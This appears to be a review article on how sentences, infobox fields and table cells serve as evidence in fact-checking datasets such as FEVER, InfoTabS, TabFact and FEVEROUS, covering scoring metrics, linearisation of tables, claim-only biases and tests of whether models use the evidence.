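# Sentences, Infobox Fields and Table Cells as Evidence in Factuality Datasets for Language Models

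## Sentences, infobox fields and table cells as evidence

A factuality dataset is a collection of claims or questions, each paired with the evidence that settles it. Researchers use these datasets to train language models to check facts and to measure how well they do it. The evidence mostly comes from Wikipedia, where the same fact can appear in a sentence, in the infobox (the summary box in the corner of the page) or in a table. The form a dataset uses is its evidence type. Most of the large datasets use sentences, but TabFact (2019) uses tables, InfoTabS (2020) uses infoboxes, and a few later ones mix the forms. A model trained on one type may not work well on another, which matters when a checker trained on sentences is used on pages full of tables.

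### From claim to verdict

In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) divide fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification. The datasets discussed here skip claim detection, which is picking out the statements worth checking, because they come with claims already written, such as "Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879".

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 185,445 claims and a simple baseline system that carries out the remaining steps. The system searches Wikipedia for the pages closest to the claim, ideally including the page on Einstein. It ranks the sentences on those pages by their similarity to the claim and keeps the top few. A classifier then reads the claim alongside those sentences and outputs a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information (NEI).

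Guo and colleagues prefer the word "supported" to "true" because it is weaker. A checker usually treats its source as correct, so if Wikipedia had Einstein's birthday wrong, a checker that repeated the mistake would still be scored as correct.

Professional fact-checkers also need reasons for a verdict. *Show Me the Work* (2025) lists explanation as a fourth task, after claim detection, evidence retrieval and the verdict, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) generates whole fact-checking articles. Both tasks follow the verdict, so an error in the evidence or the verdict can carry through to them.

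The verdict step closely resembles an older task, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI system classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. If the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, these three labels correspond to the three verdicts. Thorne and colleagues point out that an NLI system is given its premise, while a fact-checker has to find one, which can be hard even when the evidence is easy to interpret. Their example is the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. A sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island refutes it, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

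### How datasets keep score

The answer key used to score a system contains a verdict for each claim and, in many datasets, gold evidence, the evidence units that the dataset records as correct. An evidence unit is the smallest piece of a source that the dataset marks, such as one sentence or one cell. Some claims need several units together, and some have more than one sufficient set of units. Thorne and colleagues require a system to return one complete set.

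Label accuracy is the simplest measure. It is the share of claims on which the predicted verdict matches the recorded one. For N claims, with recorded verdicts yᵢ and predicted verdicts ŷᵢ,

accuracy = (number of claims with ŷᵢ = yᵢ) / N.

How good an accuracy score is depends on the number of labels. FEVER's test set has three labels in equal numbers, so random guessing gets about 33%. TabFact has only two, so guessing gets about 50%. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABFACT*, dropped the neutral label after finding that annotators disagreed about it and easily confused it with "refuted".

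Label accuracy counts a correct verdict even if the system reached it from the wrong evidence. FEVER therefore uses a stricter measure that counts a correct supported or refuted verdict only if the system also returned a complete set of gold sentences. The FEVEROUS score applies the same idea to sentences and cells together.

Recall@k measures the search, separately from the verdict, by comparing the first k units the system retrieved with the gold evidence. Datasets make this comparison differently, so two figures called "Recall@5" may not be comparable. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports the share of the gold evidence that the search covered. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) counts a claim as a success if at least one gold unit appears among the first five. Suppose the claim is that Einstein was older than Niels Bohr, which needs two birth dates, and the search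 finds only Einstein's. FactNet's rule gives 1, the coverage rule gives 0.5, and a rule that requires the complete set gives 0.

Precision is the share of returned units that are gold. Unlike recall, it falls when a system returns extra units that are not gold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R). It can also be computed for each verdict label, and macro F1 is the unweighted average of those scores. A known weakness of precision is that annotators never find every usable piece of evidence, so a system can lose points for returning a good sentence that nobody marked.

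These scores should be reported alongside that of a claim-only baseline, a model that receives the claim without evidence and predicts the verdict. It should do no better than chance or always predicting the most common label, but it often does, because annotators' wording can hint at the verdict. For example, if false claims contain "not" more often than true ones, a model can learn to label "Einstein was not born in 1879" as false from the wording alone. A model can reach respectable accuracy by learning such patterns, without using the evidence.

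### One birthday in three forms

Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts as triples of a subject, a property and a value. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the subject is Albert Einstein, the property is date of birth and the value is 1879-03-14. The triple states all three parts, but the sentence, infobox field or table cell that carries the fact on a Wikipedia page often leaves out at least one, and which one depends on the form.

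As a sentence, the fact might read "He was born in Ulm on 14 March 1879." This states the relation in ordinary words but doesn't name the subject, which the reader has to recover from an earlier sentence or the page title. FEVER's annotators could use the page title for this, though the dataset does not record when they did. The wording can also vary without limit. Another article might say that Einstein's parents had their first child in Ulm in March 1879, and the reader would have to work out that this child was Albert.

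An infobox field is one key with its value, so the fact appears as "Born: 14 March 1879". The field has no pronoun to resolve, but it also has no name or verb. The reader has to know that it describes the subject of the page and that "Born" followed by a date gives the date of birth. The full field usually includes the birthplace too, so the reader has to distinguish two relations under the same key. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *INFOTABS*, call this kind of material semi-structured because it places free text in a layout that doesn't follow a fixed database schema. Christmann, Saha Roy and Weikum (2022), in *Conversational Question Answering on Heterogeneous Sources*, describe infobox entries as much like database facts but less clean. For instance, a birthplace may come as one string with the city and country run together.

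As a table cell, the fact is just "14 March 1879". Here is a small table of physicists made up for illustration:

| Physicist | Born | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 14 March 1879 | 18 April 1955 |
| Marie Curie | 7 November 1867 | 4 July 1934 |
| Max Planck | 23 April 1858 | 4 October 1947 |
| Niels Bohr | 7 October 1885 | 18 November 1962 |

A table cell contains only a value. Its subject is at the start of the row and its relation is at the top of the column, so a reader who picks the wrong header gets the wrong fact. For example, if a table lists birth and death dates in adjacent columns, a careless reader could take the 1955 death date in Einstein's row as support for the claim that he was born that year. Real tables can be harder to read because their headers may have several levels. Aly and colleagues address this by attaching context to every unit: the page title, the section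 titles and, for a cell, the nearest row and column headers. This context helps the reader but does not itself count as evidence.

Some of the difficulty does not depend on the form of the evidence. Checking the claim that Einstein was born in the nineteenth century requires the same small inference from the year 1879, whether the date comes from a sentence, an infobox field or a table cell.

### A claim that no single cell can settle

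To check the claim "Max Planck is the oldest person in the table", taking "oldest" to mean born first, a reader has to compare Planck's birth date with every other date in the column, so the evidence is the whole column. Aly and colleagues instruct their annotators to mark every cell in a row or column when a claim depends on all of its entries.

Refuting such a claim can take much less evidence. Two birth dates, Einstein's and that of anyone in the table born earlier, are enough to reject "Albert Einstein is the oldest person in the table". The amount of evidence needed depends on the verdict as well as the claim.

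Sentences can require comparison just as tables can. If four sentences each give one physicist's date of birth, a reader must compare the dates to find the eldest, unless another sentence says that Planck was the eldest of the four. A table makes the comparison easier by putting the values in one column, and it also fixes which people are compared. "The oldest person in the table" therefore has a definite answer, whereas a search for "the oldest physicist" in a body of articles might miss someone older in another article.

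### Turning a layout into text

A standard language model takes a string of text as input, so an infobox or table must first be converted into one, a step called linearisation. The choice of method determines how much of the interpretation a reader would do is left to the model.

In one of several methods, Gupta and colleagues turn each field into a sentence with the template "The k of t are v", where t is the infobox title, k the key and v the value. The result is clumsy but readable for equipment in an infobox on dressage, but it would be nonsense for "born", so they add a special rule, "t was k on v". Einstein's field then becomes "Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879", which is the claim word for word. The person who wrote the rule has supplied the missing subject and verb, so the model only has to match two sentences. Another method keeps the bare keys and values, separated by punctuation,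 and the model must infer the relation.

Tables get similar treatment. One of Chen and colleagues' templates would turn the opening row above into something like "row one's physicist is Albert Einstein; the born is 14 March 1879". Christmann and colleagues join each header to its cell with "is" and put the page title in front. Their evidence unit is a whole row rather than a cell, so it always includes both the name and the date.

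Large tables cause a further problem because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Chen and colleagues shorten their tables by keeping only the columns that contain something the claim mentions. Applied literally to the claim about Planck, that rule would keep the column of names and remove the birth dates. If a model then got the claim wrong, it would be because the evidence was missing, regardless of how well it had learned to read tables.

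### Form, size and the search

The three versions of Einstein's birthday differ almost only in form, since each is a single unit that the reader already has. Published datasets rarely differ only in form. The size of the evidence often changes too, from one sentence to a table of dozens of cells, and so does the retrieval setting, meaning whether the system has to find the evidence or receives it with the claim.

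| Dataset | Built by | Form | Size | Retrieval setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Thorne and colleagues | Sentences | About 1.2 sentences per claim | Found, in the introductions of Wikipedia pages |
| InfoTabS | Gupta and colleagues | Infobox fields | A whole infobox, or one part of a large one | Handed over |
| TabFact | Chen and colleagues | Table cells | A whole table, on average 14 rows by 5 or 6 columns | Handed over |
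| FEVEROUS | Aly and colleagues | Sentences and cells, with infoboxes treated as tables | On average 1.4 sentences and 3.3 cells per claim | Found, anywhere in a Wikipedia article except its references |
| FactNet's fact-checking task | Shen and colleagues | Sentences, infobox fields and cells | One or more single units | Found, in a fixed copy of Wikipedia |

These combinations of evidence form and task are not fixed. Schlichtkrull, Karpukhin and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Verification and Reranking for Open Fact Checking Over Tables*, used TabFact without supplying the table, so their system had to find the right one before reading it. This changed the task but kept tables as the form of evidence.

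Suppose a system scores 70% on a dataset like FEVER and 80% on one like TabFact (the figures are invented). This gap doesn't show that tables are easier to read than sentences, because the tasks differ in other ways. On the sentence dataset, the system had to search for evidence, and it may have failed on many claims because it never found anything relevant to read. On the table dataset, it skipped the search but had to sift some 75 cells instead of a sentence or two. The sentence dataset also has three labels and the table dataset two, so 70% on the first is 37 points above guessing while 80% on the second is only 30 points above, which reverses the ranking. Comparing the scores with a claim-only baseline instead of guessing might change the ranking again.

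The annotators who wrote the claims were given different instructions. Thorne and colleagues asked for claims containing a single piece of information. Chen and colleagues paid some of their annotators extra for claims that involve counting, averaging or finding the largest value. If models struggle with arithmetic on tables, this is partly because annotators were encouraged to write claims that require it.

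A fair test of how the form of evidence matters would keep the claims and facts fixed, provide one piece of evidence at a time, and change only whether it is a sentence, an infobox field or a table cell. Deleting the infoboxes and tables from a mixed dataset does not achieve this, because it also leaves the system with less evidence. Most of the available experiments fall short of this standard, and the further they fall short, the less they can show about form.

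The type of evidence used in training may also affect what a model learns. Shen and colleagues remark, without testing it, that models trained only on sentences "may exhibit different behaviors" from models trained on semi-structured evidence. A model trained on sentences may have learned to match a subject, a relation and a value, in which case it should have little trouble with Einstein's table cell if the headers are included. Or it may have learned how one English sentence agrees or disagrees with another, in which case it might fail on "Born: 14 March 1879" even though the right date is there.

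## FEVER: checking claims against sentences

Many later fact-checking datasets follow FEVER's pattern, so it is a useful case for studying what models learn from sentence evidence. Models trained on FEVER learned a good deal from the wording of the claims alone.

### How annotators wrote and labelled the claims

Thorne and colleagues used 50 annotators and split the work into two stages. In the writing stage, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims about the page's subject. Claims drawn from that sentence alone would have been little more than paraphrases, so the annotator could also use the opening sentence of any page the sentence linked to. The annotator then altered the claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, replacing an entity or relation with a similar or dissimilar one, or making them more general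 or more specific. Many annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this, but the problem persisted.

In the labelling stage, annotators knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They read the introductions of that page and the pages linked from it, could add other pages, and marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. They were supposed to rely on those sentences, not on what they already knew. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is NEI.

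Most claims need very little evidence. About 17% require combining sentences, and about 12% draw on more than one page. The evidence that annotators marked is accurate but incomplete. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no time limit, for evidence on 1% of the claims. Compared with the experts' evidence, the ordinary annotators' evidence had a precision of 95% but a recall of 72%. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films.

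### Scoring, and the claims with no evidence

The FEVER score requires both the right verdict and a complete set of gold evidence, and a system may submit at most five sentences per claim, as *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) explains. NEI claims have no gold evidence, so only the label matters for them. Since a third of the test claims are NEI, a system that always answers NEI scores 33.3% without retrieving any evidence. Thorne and colleagues' baseline scored slightly less, 31.87%, with a label accuracy of 50.91%.

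Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of the baseline's errors. In 58% of them, the search had found no correct evidence, while in 14% it had found suitable evidence but the classifier got the verdict wrong. In 22%, the system had retrieved usable evidence that no annotator had marked. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) describes a public competition on the dataset. The organisers partly addressed the missing annotations by annotating new evidence that the competing systems found and adding it to the test set.

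NEI claims also complicate training, because a classifier learns from pairs of claims and evidence, and NEI claims have no evidence. Thorne and colleagues tried substituting either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that their search ranked closest to the claim. When they gave the classifier gold sentences, training with random sentences produced an accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 80.8% for sentences from the closest page. In the full system, however, training with random sentences produced the lower FEVER score, 23.5% compared with 32.6%. A random sentence is so obviously unrelated to the claim that the classifier only has to detect a difference in subject. A real search returns sentences on the right subject that still don't settle the claim, and the classifier trained on random sentences often misclassified these as support or refutation.

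A classifier of the same design, trained on a general NLI corpus and not on FEVER, scored 38.5% with gold sentences, not far above guessing. Moving from one collection of English sentences to another was enough to cause this poor result, even though the evidence type stayed the same. Any experiment that moves a model from sentences to tables has to allow for this kind of loss from the change of dataset alone.

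### What the claims give away

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT to predict FEVER's labels from the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label, and was only about 8 points behind the leading system from the shared task, which also read evidence.

To find out how, they looked for phrases that go with particular labels. They ranked each phrase w and label l by local mutual information,

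LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ),

which is high when a phrase is both common and strongly associated with the label. The top phrases for refuted claims were nearly all negations. About 20% of FEVER's training claims are refuted, but 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims, as are 90% of "yet to" and 88% of "failed to". These are the traces of annotators making true claims false in the easiest way.

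The model might instead have drawn on facts from BERT's training text, which included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues checked this by training a simpler model twice, once with pretrained word representations and once with random ones, which carry no outside knowledge. It scored 57.3% with the pretrained representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing came from wording.

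Evidence still helps. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. Without the NEI (not enough info) claims, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%, so evidence added only 13 points on the supported and refuted claims.

A high claim-only score shows that a model could ignore the evidence, not that a model with evidence actually does. For that, Schuster and colleagues built what they called a symmetric test set. They took a claim and its evidence and wrote a second pair about the opposite fact, then crossed the two pairs:

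| | Evidence: Roth "is an English actor and director" | Evidence: Roth "is an American actor and director" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim now appears once with each label, so a model that reads only the claim gets exactly half of them right. The test set expands 239 FEVER claim-evidence pairs to 956. The three FEVER-trained models tested on it all received the evidence. They include NSMN, the leading shared-task system, and ESIM, an older NLI model.

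| Model | FEVER development set, supported and refuted claims | Symmetric test | Symmetric test after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | not tried |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 61.6% |

Wording probably explains only part of the drop. Half of the evidence in the new test is invented and often contradicts Wikipedia, so a model that has memorized Tim Roth's nationality is also at a disadvantage. Schuster and colleagues would count errors caused by memorized facts as failures too, because Wikipedia changes and a checker should follow the current page.

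The last column of the table shows their remedy, which was to give more weight in training to claims that contain a give-away phrase but don't have the label it usually signals, such as true claims with "did not". This raised scores on the symmetric test by about 3 points but lowered BERT's score on FEVER itself, where the cues still help, by 1.6 points. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) did better by training the main model alongside a claim-only one, so that the main model learned little from examples that could be labeled from the claim's wording alone. This raised BERT's symmetric score by 9.8 points. In a later comparison in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), the best score was still only 66.3%.

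*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) found the same problem by keeping FEVER claims fixed and swapping the evidence. Classifiers that could see the claim reached about 84% accuracy on the original pairs but were slow to change their answers when the evidence changed. The language model was GPT-2, which is very old, so the result is better evidence about FEVER than about current systems.

The cues are in the claims, so they would have predicted labels just as well if FEVER's evidence had been tables. Aly and colleagues took steps to limit them in FEVEROUS. The cues also make transfer experiments harder to interpret. If a FEVER-trained model does badly on a table dataset, the reason may be that "did not" no longer predicts the label there, rather than that the model cannot read cells.

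### What a sentence loses outside its document

One of FEVER's claims is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", and the sentence that refutes it begins "He played point guard for the Lakers". Away from Johnson's page, "he" could mean any former Lakers player, and a search for "Magic Johnson" may miss the sentence because it doesn't contain his name. A sentence can also depend on its page for a date, a place or a full name. Thorne and colleagues give the example of "United", which clearly means Manchester United on David Beckham's page but could mean an airline elsewhere.

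Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, measured how much restoring this context helps. Their dataset, PrimeFacts, comes from 13,106 articles by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. As evidence, they used the sentences in which a journalist had linked to a listed source, 49,718 links in all, and removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. Language models then rewrote each sentence to stand alone. For example, "He took office in 2019" might become a sentence that names Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the presidency of Ukraine and the month.

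They tested retrieval by using each claim as a query over the evidence from all the articles, with a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. A claim scores 1/r if the first relevant sentence is at rank r, and 0 if none is in the top ten. The average was 0.43 for the original sentences and between 0.46 and 0.59 for the rewritten ones, depending on which of six models rewrote them. To test verdicts, they gave the models the evidence from the claim's own article. Rewriting raised macro F1 by 4 to 7 points with two labels, and by 0 to 7 points with five.

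Sahitaj and colleagues also report larger gains, of 10 to 20 points, but only when the model chooses its own evidence from the whole article. This changes both the facts selected and their wording, so the smaller figures are a better measure of missing context.

Even these may be too high, because the rewriting model saw the claim as well as the article. It could have added words from the claim, which would make the rewrite easier to find with a search that counts shared words. Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites were the easiest to find, and they were also the least faithful to the originals on an automatic test of whether the rewrite entails the source sentence. Two annotators found no factual inconsistencies in 100 rewrites by another model, Qwen3-235B, but an accurate rewrite can still borrow wording from the claim. The experiment needs repeating with a rewriting model that never sees the claim.

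Gupta and colleagues' templates do much the same for an infobox field. A table cell leaves out more context than a sentence does, so the missing context probably matters more for cells, but PrimeFacts has no cells to test this on.

### Evidence inside a longer text

A search usually returns more text than the model needs, so the model has to pick out the relevant part. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested how well five open models do this. They put the gold evidence for each claim at one of eleven depths in a prompt and filled the rest with Wikipedia's article on the llama. The prompts ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

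Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt, and it tended to fall as the prompt grew. On FEVEROUS claims, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62% with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. It scored between 52% and 63% when the evidence was in the middle of the filler, so the evidence gave little or no benefit there. The newer and larger Qwen3-32B scored between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the same position. This suggests that the weakness is shrinking, although filler such as an article about llamas is easier to ignore than search results on the same subject as the claim. FEVEROUS evidence includes cells as well as sentences, but the results do not separate them.

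These models also did better than chance without evidence, but for a different reason than BERT did. They had not been trained on the datasets' labels, so their scores of 53% to 64% on FEVEROUS and on HOVER, a dataset of claims that combine several facts, probably reflect facts learned in pretraining. They scored 72% to 83% on ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims, but the reported figures imply that giving every claim the most common label would score roughly 70%.

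Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *AfrIFact* that giving models evidence does not consistently improve their accuracy. The dataset has more than 18,000 claims about health or about culture and news, in ten African languages and English. Averaged over the African languages, GPT-5.2's score on health claims fell from 82.5% without evidence to 78.6% with it, while its score on culture and news claims rose from 79.6% to 81.9%.

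In this experiment, "without evidence" means that the model received the full document, and "with evidence" means that it received the document plus the relevant sentences, marked out separately. A good reader could find those sentences unaided, so the experiment measures how much it helps to point them out. Azime and colleagues suggest that models often rely on their own knowledge, but this result need not mean that the model ignores what it reads. One of their error analyses suggests that pointing out the sentences can hurt because, on health claims, it pushed the model towards answering NEI.

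Training changed the result in one domain, health. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on their data, with and without marked sentences. On health claims, its best version scored 60.0% with the marked sentences and 47.2% without them. On culture and news, the difference was half a point.

### Recent results, and whether they include tables

In the newest study of FEVER itself, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (November 2026) followed the gold evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a 9-billion-parameter model. The evidence was all text, and the claims came from FEVER, its adversarial sequel FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web.

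They began with small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. A single search retrieved a complete gold evidence set for 226 of the 228 claims that had one. The system still wrongly answered NEI on 34 supported or refuted claims, and in 33 of those cases the model had the full evidence. In 15 of the 33, the model gave no definite verdict. In the other 18 it gave one, but the system's consistency checks overturned it. For one claim about Labor Day, the model's reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field, and the checks changed this to NEI.

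Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full collections, which included some 20 million Wikipedia passages. More elaborate search strategies did not recover the loss. On the Wikipedia claims, the fall was concentrated among those labelled NEI. Thorne and colleagues had a similar problem in 2018, when related but uninformative sentences led their classifier to a definite verdict. Some of these claims may also be mislabelled, since a collection that size could contain evidence the annotators missed.

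Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, attributed more of the errors to retrieval. They tested nine models on four text datasets, including AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER, and found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On ClimateCheck, which matches social media posts to scientific abstracts, retrieved evidence made language models less accurate, and the best score (62%) came from a model that saw only the claims. The two studies are compatible, since the remaining errors come from misreading the evidence when it is easy to find, but evidence in a large collection is often hard to find.

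Tables appear in a small part of one recent collection. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sampled 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks that ask whether a document supports a statement. They used language models to flag doubtful labels, then checked the flagged examples by hand. About 7% of the sample was mislabelled and 9% was ambiguous. Correcting the mislabelled examples and removing the ambiguous ones moved MiniCheck, a small model built for fact verification, from second to fifth among nine models. A gap of a few points between two models on such a benchmark may therefore be only label noise.

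Seo and colleagues describe only one of the 14 benchmarks, CoverBench, as containing tables. It mixes financial tables and other structured data with complex text. MiniCheck got a macro F1 of 82.0 on a group of 11 text benchmarks but only 59.3 on CoverBench. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, dropped less, from 85.4 to 75.1. The tables may not account for all of MiniCheck's drop, since it also fell to 74.9 on HOVER, which is all text but requires several steps of reasoning.

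Seo and colleagues then trained another small model with and without additional examples of multi-step reasoning, which they had generated from Wikipedia text. The additional examples raised its score on HOVER from 75.6 to 81.0 and on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0. Since CoverBench includes tables and the additional examples were text only, the improvement suggests that part of the benchmark's difficulty was the reasoning rather than the table layout.

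## InfoTabS: checking claims against infoboxes

InfoTabS uses infoboxes as evidence, whereas FEVER uses sentences. Each claim comes with its infobox, so models don't have to search for evidence. Gupta and colleagues collected 23,738 claims about 2,540 Wikipedia infoboxes. About a third of the claims are supported, a third refuted and a third NEI (not enough information), so random guessing would be about 33% accurate.

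### How workers wrote the claims

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read an infobox and wrote one true claim, one false claim and one that could be either. Gupta and colleagues discouraged them from restating a field, adding "not" or just changing a number, and paid a 10% bonus for claims that drew on several fields.

Few of the resulting claims are simple lookups. The infobox on dressage has the field "Mixed gender: Yes", and one claim is that both men and women compete in the sport. To check this, a reader has to know what "mixed gender" means and that dressage is a sport. Three graduate students analysed 160 development claims and found that about 49% needed common sense or world knowledge, compared with 26% in MultiNLI, an NLI corpus whose premises are sentences. Gupta and colleagues suggest that readers have to supply more knowledge themselves when the premise is an infobox. The instructions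 and the bonus probably also contributed to the difference.

Five other workers then labelled each development and test claim. Their majority vote matched the writer's label on 79% to 84% of claims, depending on the set. A model that always gave the majority label would therefore be marked wrong on one claim in five or six.

### Three test sets

Each test set has 1,800 claims about 200 infoboxes. The standard set (α1 in the papers) resembles the training data in topics and wording, so it reveals when a model has only memorized its training examples, but not when it has learned general patterns in them.

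The reworded set (α2) is meant to catch models that rely on wording. Expert annotators changed about two words per claim, turning supported claims into refuted ones and vice versa. *Incorporating External Knowledge to Enhance Tabular Reasoning* (Neeraja, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) gives an example about the actress Janet Leigh, whose infobox lists her as active from 1947 to 2004. The original claim was that her career spanned over 55 years, and the reworded one was that it spanned under 55 years. One of the paper's models labelled both as supported.

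The new-topic set (α3) uses infoboxes on subjects missing from the training data, such as diseases and festivals, to test whether models rely on patterns that only work on familiar topics. It shares 94 keys with the training data, while the standard set shares 312. Its infoboxes are also longer, with 13 fields on average instead of 9. RoBERTa, the model in most of these experiments, cuts off long input, so a low score on the new-topic set may mean that the relevant field was cut from the input.

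Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the claims alone and got 60.5% on the standard set, 48.3% on the reworded set and 48.9% on the new-topic set. The annotators left NEI claims unchanged in the reworded set, so a model can still identify those claims from their wording, which may be why the score on that set is well above chance (33%). When they trained the model with a randomly chosen infobox beside each claim, it scored slightly higher, at 65.1%, 52.6% and 50.2%. They recommend these higher figures as the baseline for any model that is said to use the evidence.

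### What a field leaves unsaid

Some keys require the reader to infer more than Einstein's "Born" did. In the New York Stock Exchange's infobox, "Volume: US$20.161 trillion (2011)" gives the value of shares traded, but the field doesn't mention trading. The same key can also stand for different relations. Eva Mendes's infobox has "Children: 2", while Janet Leigh's has "Children: Kelly Curtis, Jamie Lee Curtis". To check that each has two children, a reader can take the number directly from Mendes's field but has to count the names in Leigh's.

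A single field can also contain several facts. *Logical Inference for Counting on Semi-structured Tables* (Kurosawa and Yanaka, 2022) gives the example of Joe Biden's infobox, where the "Spouse(s)" field lists two wives, the year of each marriage and the year the first wife died.

Neeraja and colleagues added definitions from a dictionary or Wikipedia to supply what the keys leave out, choosing the sense that best fit the context. For the claim that Julius Caesar was buried in Rome, defining "resting place" as somewhere people bury the dead helped the model switch from NEI to supported. The method also wrongly defined "Born" as a British nuclear physicist because it had found the entry for Max Born. Adding definitions to their best system raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the standard set and about 1 point on each of the other sets.

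### Turning an infobox into text

Gupta and colleagues' fixed template ("The k of t are v") produces "The Founded of New York Stock Exchange are May 17, 1792". Neeraja and colleagues wrote templates that depend on the type of value and the category of the page. Their template for dates gives "New York Stock Exchange was Founded on May 17, 1792", and they add an opening sentence saying that the exchange is an organization. For Eva Mendes, "The Children of Eva Mendes are 2" becomes "The number of children of Eva Mendes are 2". After this change, the model's label for the claim that she has two children changed from NEI to supported, which is correct.

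Another option is to replace the sentences with a list of fields and values, such as "Type: Stock exchange; Founded: May 17, 1792; Currency: United States dollar". Gupta and colleagues also tried keeping only the one or three templated sentences closest in meaning to the claim.

| What RoBERTa-large received with the claim | Standard | Reworded | New topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random infobox | 65.1% | 52.6% | 50.2% |
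| The closest sentence | 65.3% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| The three closest sentences | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| All fields, fixed template | 74.9% | 65.6% | 64.9% |
| All fields, templates by value type | 75.3% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| All fields, structured list | 75.1% | 69.0% | 64.6% |
| Human majority vote | 84.0% | 83.9% | 79.3% |

The three ways of presenting the whole infobox score within about a point of each other on the standard and new-topic sets. The list leads only on the reworded set, by 2.5 to 3.5 points. More grammatical text hardly improves the scores, although it is much easier for a person to read.

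Typed templates can also produce well-formed sentences that are wrong. One produced "The Total area of Cusco is 435,114", but the figure is almost certainly the Peruvian city's population. City infoboxes often use the key "Total" under a heading such as "Area" or "Population", so the key alone is ambiguous. The template's author guessed, and nothing in the sentence given to the model marks it as a guess.

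Neeraja and colleagues ranked each infobox's fields by how closely their words matched the claim's and kept the top four. In their full system, which also gained several points from first training on sentence NLI, this raised accuracy on the new-topic test set from 66.8% to 69.0% but slightly lowered it on the other two. The infobox on fluorine shows why dropping fields can help. The field on the element's discovery was near the end, where RoBERTa's length limit cut it off, and shortening the infobox brought it back. For a painting by Poussin, the method dropped the field needed to check the claim, because the claim was about where the painting is "stored" and the field's key was "Location".

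### Removing the evidence

These scores don't show whether the model used the fields that settle each claim. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* by altering the infoboxes and seeing how the predictions changed. They used RoBERTa-large with the fixed template, which had scored 74.9% on the standard set.

Five workers marked the fields relevant to each development and test claim, and the majority vote determined which fields counted as relevant. The researchers then removed those fields, which should have changed the model's supported and refuted verdicts to NEI if it had relied on them. They also removed irrelevant fields, added new ones and shuffled the order, none of which should normally affect a supported or refuted verdict. The table gives the share of wrong responses, averaged over the three test sets and grouped by the model's original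 verdict.

| Change to the infobox | Correct response | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove relevant fields | Switch to NEI, or stay there | 75.8% | 78.6% | 7.7% |
| Remove an irrelevant field | Keep the verdict | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Add a field with a new key | Keep the verdict, unless it was NEI | 3.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Shuffle the fields | Keep the verdict | 12.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% |

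When the relevant fields were removed, about three-quarters of the supported and refuted verdicts did not change to NEI. In most of these cases the model kept its original answer. A few of those answers may be defensible, since a claim can conflict with more than one field or a reader may already know the fact, but the rate is far too high for such cases to explain most of it. Shuffling the fields has a smaller effect, but it is harder to justify because their order carries no information about the claim.

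Gupta, Bhat and colleagues also worked out which fields the model depended on by removing one at a time and recording those whose removal changed the verdict. They did this for about 4,600 supported and refuted claims. The model got 70% of them right, which breaks down as follows:

- It depended on all the relevant fields for 21% of the claims.
- It depended on some of them for 12%.
- It depended on none of them for 37%.

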